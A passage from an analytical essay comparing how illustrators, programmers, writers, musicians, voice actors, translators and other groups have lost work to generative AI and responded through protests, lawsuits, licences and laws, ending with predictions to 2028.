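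For illustrators, the 17 per cent fall in freelance posts is still the best measurement. Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?*, a company blog post, gives a larger fall of 33 per cent in job posts for computer graphic artists in 2025, compared with 8 per cent for all jobs. Creative directors did better, which fits the idea that AI takes over drawing before decision-making. Long-term pay data are less useful. Adobe, which sells image generators, calculates that fine artists' real pay fell by 12.1 per cent over a decade, but there were no usable image generators for most of that time.

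Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, found no broad fall in artists' earnings up to 2024. He compared artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, which ranged from 0.04 for dancers to 0.70 for music directors and composers. Earnings followed similar paths in the more and less exposed occupations, though some exposed ones had weaker job growth in 2023. This is weak evidence about composers who now compete with Suno, because the data end early and the ranking is based on language models, not music generators.

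The evidence is weakest for voice, because American job statistics count voice actors together with other actors. The nearest substitute is the number of jobs for broadcast announcers and radio DJs, which has fallen by roughly 21 per cent since May 2022, according to official figures cited in JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*. But radio stations were cutting presenters long before voices could be cloned, and few audiobook narrators work in radio.

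### Forecasts from industry bodies

Musicians' groups often cite a forecast of lost income. In December 2024 CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for creators, published a study predicting that music creators would have 24 per cent of their income at risk by 2028, and film and television creators 21 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about how many AI songs and films people will buy and how far these will replace human work. CISAC's members also negotiate licence fees with AI companies, so a large predicted loss helps their case.

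In January 2024 a consultancy working for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups used a survey of 300 executives to predict that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. A count of more than 200,000 lost American creative and media jobs doesn't confirm the prediction, because it starts in November 2022, more than a year before the forecast, covers a different set of industries and includes losses from every cause.

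### Do the two rankings agree?

The table leaves out forecasts. The reaction ranks are a judgement based on each field's protests, lawsuits, contracts and laws, and two fields tie for second place.

| Field | Best evidence of lost work | Rank by loss | Rank by reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Freelance writing posts down about 30 per cent relative to manual work | 1 | 1 |
| Code | Freelance software posts down about 21 per cent; fewer young developers employed | 2 | 5 |
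| Images | Freelance image posts down about 17 per cent | 3 | 4 |
| Music | No broad fall in artists' earnings up to 2024 | Unknown | 2 |
| Voice | No direct measure | Unknown | 2 |

Code generators are the main counterexample to the idea that protest follows loss. The gap between 21 per cent for programmers and 17 per cent for illustrators is too small to prove that programmers lost more, but they seem to have lost about as much and protested far less. Music and voice generators met strong reactions before anyone had measured a loss.

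Even for text, lost work and protest coincide partly because the category combines different groups of writers. The copywriters who lost freelance jobs are mostly not the people suing. Their customers often own the rights to what they write, so they have no copyright to enforce. The novelists and newspapers who sue own their work, and the novelists in *Kadrey* lost partly because they couldn't show that AI had reduced their sales.

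### Translators

Translators have faced competition from AI for longer than anyone else in the five fields. Google switched its free translation service to neural networks in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Yilmaz and colleagues, in a study covered by the research review *AI and jobs* (2025), found that customers of a freelance site then bought fewer human translations. They cut back more on analytical texts than on texts with cultural or emotional content. *AI and jobs* also reports that after ChatGPT, the number of writing and translation jobs fell faster than the number of freelancers competing for them.

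Many translators kept working, but their work changed in ways that a count of translators would mostly miss. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (roughly, "Is AI taking translators' jobs?"), reports industry figures from China, where the number of translators is still growing by 0.9 per cent a year but 99.1 per cent of professionals now work with AI. Machines alone deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks, and people correct machine drafts in about another 40 per cent. The industry's output shrank in 2025, although the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation.

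In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*. Among illustrators, the figures were 26 and 37 per cent. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, and they can't always know why a customer left. Both weaknesses affect the figures for both groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either group's figures alone.

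Translators reported more damage than illustrators, yet they had no equivalent of the ArtStation protest and brought hardly any lawsuits. One reason may be that machine translation improved gradually, so there was no single month when everyone's work changed. Another may be that translators were used to poor treatment. Publishers Weekly quotes a 1969 manifesto in which the writers' organisation PEN America complained that translators' "names are usually forgotten, they are grotesquely underpaid", and PEN was still documenting low pay and missing credits in 2026. Readers who never knew a translator's name are also unlikely to notice when a machine replaces that translator.

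The law also affects whether translators protest. Someone who translates a washing machine manual normally has no claim to the text afterwards. Literary translators are better placed because a translation can have its own copyright, but they depend on publishers for work and rarely have the money to sue.

The Society of Authors began a campaign for human translators in June 2025. The American Literary Translators Association joined the case against OpenAI only in autumn 2026, three years after the Authors Guild had sued. It announced its brief, filed with 11 other organisations, on 18 November. The organisations warn that AI could turn translators into "primarily editors of large language model outputs", which many commercial translators would say they already are.

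### The forecast that artists would go first

In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, the investment firm a16z published a forecast that AI would replace artists "long before" programmers. *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues) argued mainly that a program has to work, so a person must check AI-written code, which takes almost as much effort as writing it, while a picture doesn't have to pass such a test. It put the cost of generating a picture at about a tenth of a cent, compared with at least $10 for an hour of an artist's time, or roughly 10,000 times as much.

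They were right about the cost of pictures and admitted that predictions were uncertain. The tools of the time also gave them some support. Copilot had at best doubled programmers' speed, and in one study 40 per cent of the code it wrote for high-risk situations had security flaws.

By 2026 the prediction about programmers looked much less accurate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering tasks rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. Several developers told Otis College's researchers that AI now writes most of their code, and one called the work of implementation "mostly automated". The need for correctness helps generators as well as programmers, because software can test code automatically, so generators can now find and fix many of their own mistakes.

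The forecast also left out what customers want. An art director at a game studio told the same researchers that the studio used no AI, mainly because its fans were "pretty aggressively not into it". Few customers insist on handwritten code. Otis College's researchers add that developers are judged on what they deliver, while animators are judged on whether their work is original, so a developer risks less by giving work to AI.

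Part of the forecast has held up. Someone still has to decide what a program should do and keep it maintainable, and experienced programmers haven't suffered the losses that beginners have. But the best comparable figures, falls of 17 per cent for images and 21 per cent for software, provide no evidence that artists were replaced long before programmers.

### Fear and loss

Many people shared a16z's expectation in 2022, and this may explain the timing of the protests better than actual losses do. Artists filled ArtStation with protest images only four months after Stable Diffusion's release, when few can have known how much work they would lose. Hollywood actors went on strike partly over scans that studios might use in the future. One engineer interviewed by Kyi and colleagues also judged AI mainly by the threat it might pose later.

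Fear of losing work can also be much more common than actual loss. In a 2026 poll of 1,250 American workers, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had found a role that AI created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

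But fear of losing income doesn't explain why translators, who had lost more, protested less than illustrators. In the Society of Authors' survey, 77 per cent of translators and 78 per cent of illustrators expected AI to reduce their future income.

Fear of losing work can even discourage protest. Some creative workers in Otis College's interviews hid their use of AI because they feared losing their jobs. The Bangladeshi freelancers who expected AI to replace them mostly used it anyway, since refusing would have made them slower than their competitors. Young programmers are in a similar position, because publicly objecting to AI tools when applying for a first job gives employers another reason to hire someone else.

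## Which explanations fit all five fields, and what do they predict?

No single explanation fits every field and every kind of reaction. Visible output best fits where protests happened, and strong copyright claims best fit where lawsuits did. Licences and contracts appear where a few owners or a union can bargain for many people. The voice statutes appeared where copyright left a gap and organised performers wanted to fill it. Five cases can't prove any of this. Better evidence comes from comparing people who differ in only one or two respects, and from testing predictions about disputes that are still forming.

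### A scorecard

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence for each field.

- A high score for copyright means that creators or owners have strong claims over copying.
- Ownership scores high if a few companies own most of the valuable work and don't depend on selling AI.
- Unions score high if many of the field's professionals can strike.
- Output is visible if customers see or hear it directly, whether or not they realise that AI made it.

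| Field | Strong copyright claims | Concentrated owners | Unions | Visible output | Lost income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Images | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Music | High | High | Medium | High | Unknown |
| Text | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Voice | Low | Low | High | High | Unknown |

The next table scores the reactions in the same way.

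| Field | Protest | Copyright lawsuits | Licences and contracts | New laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Images | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Music | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Text | High | High | High | Low |
| Voice | High | Low | High | High |

The visibility of a generator's output is the only explanation that matches the level of protest in all five fields. Voice actors went on strike even though they had weak copyright claims and no small group of large rights holders on their side. Illustrators protested early and loudly without a union. Programmers seem to have lost about as much freelance work as illustrators but protested far less.

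In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) describes how the public reacts to AI work it can see. AI videos and songs good enough to spread on social media draw angry replies, which get angrier as the work gets better. Some people liked a video until they learned that AI had helped make it. Google says that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, but no comparable crowd complains about that. Guadamuz is describing social media feeds rather than counting posts, but the surveys and experiments on AI labels point the same way.

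Copyright predicts the order of the fields by number of lawsuits almost correctly. It doesn't explain why text has so many more suits than music, but the number of owners may. Three large record companies can bring only a few suits, while thousands of authors and hundreds of newspapers can bring many. A single music suit can still be very large. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley want nearly $50 million from Anthropic over lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. They also accuse the company of removing identifying information. The maximum awards for wilful infringement and for removing copyright information add up to $175,000 a song, or about $48 million in total.

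Licences and contracts need somebody who can sign for a large group. The higher of each field's scores for owners and unions therefore predicts few deals for code, a moderate number for images and text, and many for music and voice. This fits every field except text, where news publishers have signed more deals than their number would suggest. They have strong copyright claims, and chatbots need fresh articles every day.

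Voice is the only field with statutes of its own, and the only one that combines weak copyright claims with strong unions. That combination could explain the statutes, but with only one case, any other feature unique to voice could explain them equally well, including phone fraud and the freedom of American states to legislate on publicity rights.

### Why five cases can't isolate a cause

Five explanations with three levels each allow 243 combinations, and we have observed only five. Two of those five include an "unknown".

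Protest is the clearest example, because four fields had a lot of it and code had little. Any trait that separates code from the others therefore fits as well as visible output does. For example, programmers use their field's generators more than people in the other fields use theirs, the largest software companies sell AI, open-source authors had already given permission to copy, and a computer can test whether code works.

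Some explanations would fit all five fields by luck. If we tossed a coin for each field to decide whether it has some irrelevant trait, the chance of getting tails for code and heads for the other four would be 1 in 32. Someone who tried 50 such traits would expect one or two to match perfectly.

The scores were also assigned after the reactions were known, a weakness that calculation can't fix. Text could reasonably score medium for visible output, because readers see AI text but rarely recognise it. The scores for visible output would then no longer match protest perfectly.

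### Closer comparisons

Artists and programmers at a game studio work for the same company, which owns what they make. Usually neither group can sue an AI company, few people in either group belong to a union, and the same players buy the game. Yet players have objected to AI art far more than to AI-written code.

The workers' own views differ much less. For its 2026 *State of the Game Industry* survey, the Game Developers Conference questioned about 2,300 people in the industry. About 64 per cent of visual and technical artists said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, as did 59 per cent of programmers. That five-point gap can't account for the difference in public reaction. Visibility therefore seems to affect which workers the public defends more than which workers are unhappy. Players may also value drawing for its own sake more than they value programming, and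 this comparison doesn't rule that out.

Comparing record labels with session musicians is a good test of the ownership explanation, because both contributed to the same recordings, which the same AI companies used. The labels own the recordings, so they could sue Suno and Udio and then sell them licences, while the session musicians' union could only sue the labels.

Musicians who want to sue an AI company directly need to own something else, and Jason Isbell's proposed class action against Suno relies on what they still own, their identities. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the plaintiffs compare the company to the *Star Trek* villains who absorb people and erase their individuality. Labels and musicians have the same visible output and evidence of copying, but only the labels have received money from Suno or Udio. Ownership probably explains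 that difference better than anything else on the scorecard.

American writers make it possible to compare copyright and unions together.

| | Writer usually owns the copyright | Employer or client usually owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Can strike | Almost nobody | Screenwriters: contract terms on AI, but no lawsuits over training |
| Can't strike | Novelists: many lawsuits and a $1.5 billion settlement, but no collective contract | Freelance copywriters: neither |

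The empty cell reflects the trade-off in American law between bargaining rights and copyright. The other three cells suggest that copyright and unions have different effects, since copyright produced payment for past copying and unions produced rules on future work. Copywriters had neither copyright nor a union and got no payment or rules, although freelance writing has the largest measured fall in jobs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because these writers work in different industries, and Hollywood studios are easier to bargain with than thousands of small businesses that want website copy.

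### Free copies of Photoshop and Office

Powerful owners of code have had no reason to complain, but AI is now giving some of them one. In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a software developer, released free versions of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere, under the name ArtCraft. Thomas reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out just over two weeks earlier (Guadamuz 2026, *Recreating Adobe*). Thomas was partly motivated by frustration with cancellation fees, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*.

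Within days Thomas had moved on to competitors to Microsoft Office (Harper, 2026, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*). Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* quotes Thomas describing the Adobe replacements as "super early alpha" and asking for help to finish them.

Thomas calls the programs clean-room versions. In a traditional clean room, one team studies a program and writes down what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. Companies used this method in the 1980s to copy the basic software inside IBM's personal computers. It was slow and expensive, so it was worth doing only for valuable programs. AI makes it cheap enough for one person to try copying Photoshop.

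Adobe would have trouble stopping an honest clean-room copy, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does. In 1995 a federal appeals court let the software company Borland copy the menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, and the ruling stood when the Supreme Court split evenly the following year. Adobe could still win if Thomas's programs contain its code or artwork. Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project yet knows whether the clean-room process stands up to scrutiny, or how much Claude wrote.

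Trade secrets won't help companies much either. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies unsure of their copyright in AI-written code are relying more on trade secrets. But American trade secret law generally lets people take apart a product they obtained legally to see how it works. Companies are left to rely on contracts, such as terms of service that forbid reverse engineering.

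### Rebuilt games

A game is easier to protect by copyright than a photo editor, because it contains characters, pictures, music and dialogue. In 2012 a federal judge ruled that a copy of *Tetris* infringed copyright by imitating the look of the game, although the copy's maker was free to use the rules.

Games have also become easier to rebuild. Hobbyists have long decompiled them, working backwards from the finished program to readable code. A game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers several years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI has made decompilation so easy that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists shared this work, is closing. Its administrator complained of "hostile forks", in which someone takes a half-finished human project and has AI complete it. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*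 (2026) quotes a similar complaint about "bad actors".

These programmers have a real grievance but almost no legal claim, because they were rebuilding games that belonged to other people. Some small studios told 404 Media that AI users regularly copy their own games by clean-room methods, but few of them could afford a lawsuit.

Large publishers have acted quickly. In early October an unofficial browser version of *Grand Theft Auto V* spread on social media and then disappeared. On 18 November, a day before *Grand Theft Auto VI* went on sale, GitHub published four takedown notices from the publisher, Take-Two Interactive, against versions for phones and computers. Take-Two claimed in only one notice that a project contained an infringing copy of the game itself, according to Van der Sar's *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub*.

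Take-Two says that someone distributed stolen files from the Xbox version of Grand Theft Auto VI on 20 November, and that Leonida, a project to run the game on PCs, opened on GitHub the next day. The Raytrace's *Take-Two has GitHub remove unofficial Grand Theft Auto VI PC port Leonida* (2026) describes a notice covering 3,007 projects, made up of Leonida and its forks (copies made by other users). Take-Two called Leonida a derivative work and also cited its own ban on reverse engineering.

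By early December another notice had removed about 6,100 projects, according to 松本 (2026), *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請*. One developer had used up a weekly Claude allowance provided by an employer. The totals exaggerate the number of separate efforts, because GitHub can remove a whole network of forks at once. Leonida is also a poor test of clean-room copying, since Take-Two says it depends on stolen files.

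Microsoft and Epic Games have sent batches of notices over AI copies of *Minecraft*, *Call of Duty* and *Fortnite* (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели ИИ — получили ИИ-клоны Minecraft, Call of Duty и Fortnite*). Parker (2026), in *Microsoft And Epic Games Suddenly Agree That AI Is Theft*, mocked the two companies for complaining. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub built Copilot from other people's public code, though Microsoft could reasonably answer that copying a whole game differs from training a model on code. Still, the notices fit the explanation that owners matter, because Microsoft had no reason to complain about code generators in 2022 but did have reason to complain about AI copies of its games in 2026.

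Anthropic responded to the copies before anyone is known to have sued it over them. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) quotes a user's post of a new instruction to Claude Code, the company's programming tool: "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". The rule also affected people who had permission. Claude refused to help a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, according to *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026). By 5 November, Anthropic had changed the rule so that Claude offers to build an original game of the same type instead (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*).

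The scorecard suggests three predictions for the period to the end of 2028:

- At least one large game publisher will sue someone over an AI-rebuilt game. If publishers send only takedown notices, the link between strong owners and lawsuits is weaker than it looks.
- Neither Adobe nor Microsoft will win a copyright ruling against a copy that uses none of its code, artwork or text. Such a ruling would mean that the weakness of copyright in code had been overstated.
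- Microsoft will not sue an AI developer for training on its code, because the argument could be used against its own products. A company such as Nintendo or Take-Two, which doesn't sell general-purpose AI models, would have more freedom to try. A suit from Microsoft would refute the idea that a stake in AI keeps software companies quiet.

Public protest is harder to predict. ArtCraft's output is easy to see, yet people who are tired of paying for Photoshop have reason to welcome it. The thousands of users who copied Leonida were not protesting against it. If the public stays on the copiers' side, then visible output causes protest only when people also sympathise with whoever is losing out.

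Open-source authors also have a new grievance. In March 2026 somebody used AI to rewrite an open-source project and released the result under a different licence, and Walled Culture argues that this makes the conditions in such licences pointless. The scorecard suggests few of these authors will sue even now, because they still charge no fee and rarely register their code. An infringement class action brought by authors who use the GNU licences would count against this prediction.

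### YouTube creators

Video creators are a useful test because they weren't among the five fields used to form the explanations. They own their videos, but most have never registered the copyrights. Ownership is spread over millions of channels, and there is no union that can strike. Their work is highly visible. On the scorecard they most resemble illustrators.

YouTube creators learned about the copying in much the same way as authors. In July 2024 the news site Proof News published a search tool for a dataset that several AI companies had used, which contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. Weeks later the YouTube creator David Millette filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. His first complaint alleged unjust enrichment and unfair competition instead of copyright infringement.

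Later plaintiffs have found a better claim under section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks, which record companies are also using against Suno. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the comedy channel h3h3Productions, based its seven suits on that section, and two golf channels joined it in several of them. The channel's owners, Ethan and Hila Klein, are unusual copyright plaintiffs because they won a well-known fair use ruling in 2017, after another creator sued them over a video that mocked his.

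Creators could claim far more under section 1201 than they could earn by licensing their videos. In early 2025 Bloomberg reported that AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage, or $10 to $40 for a ten-minute video. Under section 1201, a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the video is unregistered. A channel with 1,000 ten-minute videos could claim up to $2.5 million, compared with $10,000 to $40,000 from licensing them.

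Those licences mostly went through agents who collected footage from many creators, as we would expect when owners are scattered. YouTube could act as a much larger agent. Since December 2024 it has let creators choose whether outside companies may train on their videos, but opting in doesn't by itself bring any payment.

If the scorecard is right, creators will keep filing class actions over locks, a few law firms will handle most of them, and any regular licence income will come through agents or YouTube. Creators also won't win a collectively bargained contract or a statute of their own by the end of 2028. Winning either would show that scattered owners can organise more easily than Olson's argument allows. A ruling that YouTube's system isn't the kind of lock that section 1201 protects would be a sharper test. New suits should then become rare, because infringement claims are worth little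 without registration. If creators keep suing at the same rate, something other than the strength of their legal claims must be driving them.

### Mathematicians

AI systems have begun to prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians are poorly placed to object, for many of the same reasons as programmers in 2022. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem or the argument, so an AI company usually doesn't infringe copyright by learning a method from a paper and applying it elsewhere. Few members of the public can read the proofs these systems produce.

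Mathematicians also have nothing to license. The journal publishers Taylor & Francis and Wiley both sold AI companies access to scholarly text in 2024, but mathematicians usually give publishers their papers for free and post copies online. They work for credit, which brings them jobs, grants and prizes.

Mathematicians' complaints have been about credit and openness. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that Epoch had commissioned from dozens of mathematicians, and had access to much of it. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known. In July the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, objected when OpenAI announced its model's score soon after the closing ceremony. They had wanted AI companies to wait a week so that the students got the attention first.

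In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. The executive deleted the post.

Exaggeration is a smaller problem now that models do prove new theorems. The harder problem is dividing credit among a company, the person who guided its model and the earlier mathematicians whose partial results made the proof possible. A court can't settle that, because nobody owns a partial result.

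The scorecard therefore predicts that mathematicians will not bring copyright suits over AI proofs and that no mathematical society will negotiate a paid licence. Instead, journals, universities and prize committees will set rules on disclosure and attribution. Such a lawsuit or licence before the end of 2028 would refute this prediction.

It also predicts little protest, but mathematicians have protested unexpectedly before. In 2012 a blog post by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, started a boycott of the publisher Elsevier that thousands of academics joined. That dispute was hardly visible to the public. A similar boycott of AI companies would be good evidence that a close professional community can protest without public attention.

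### Did the reactions simply spread?

One objection is that none of these traits matters much, and that people copied one another. The law firm that filed the GitHub suit went on to represent artists and then authors. Claims over pirated books multiplied after Anthropic's settlement, and within weeks record companies tried to add a similar claim against Suno. If people did copy one another, the five fields aren't five independent cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1889 Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in hundreds of societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many had borrowed theirs from their neighbours.

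Timing could also produce differences that look structural. The Hollywood writers' contract expired on 1 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. If ChatGPT had come out that June, the writers might have signed a three-year contract that barely mentioned AI, and voice and text would score lower for contracts. Stable Diffusion reached the public a few months before ChatGPT, which is one reason artists protested before novelists.

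Imitation explains when people sued better than it explains who sued. The programmers who sued GitHub filed two months before the artists, with an experienced law firm and a complaint that others could copy. Artists, authors and musicians then sued too, but other programmers didn't, although they were best placed to hear about the case. Something about code seems to have kept them from suing.

A more careful version of the objection starts from the GitHub suit, which relied on section 1202 and went badly for the plaintiffs. If their lawyers had found a programmer with registered code and sued for infringement, an early success might have led to a dozen more suits, and code would look like an ordinary field. We can't rule this out, because we have only one history to study.

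Judge Stein's ruling on whether OpenAI's training was fair use could help separate the two accounts, because everyone will hear about it at the same time. If he rules against OpenAI, the accounts predict different lawsuits. If people mainly imitate success, new suits should appear in every field, including several from programmers. If copyright and ownership matter more, new suits should come mostly from writers, musicians, artists and video creators, while programmers and mathematicians should not sue.
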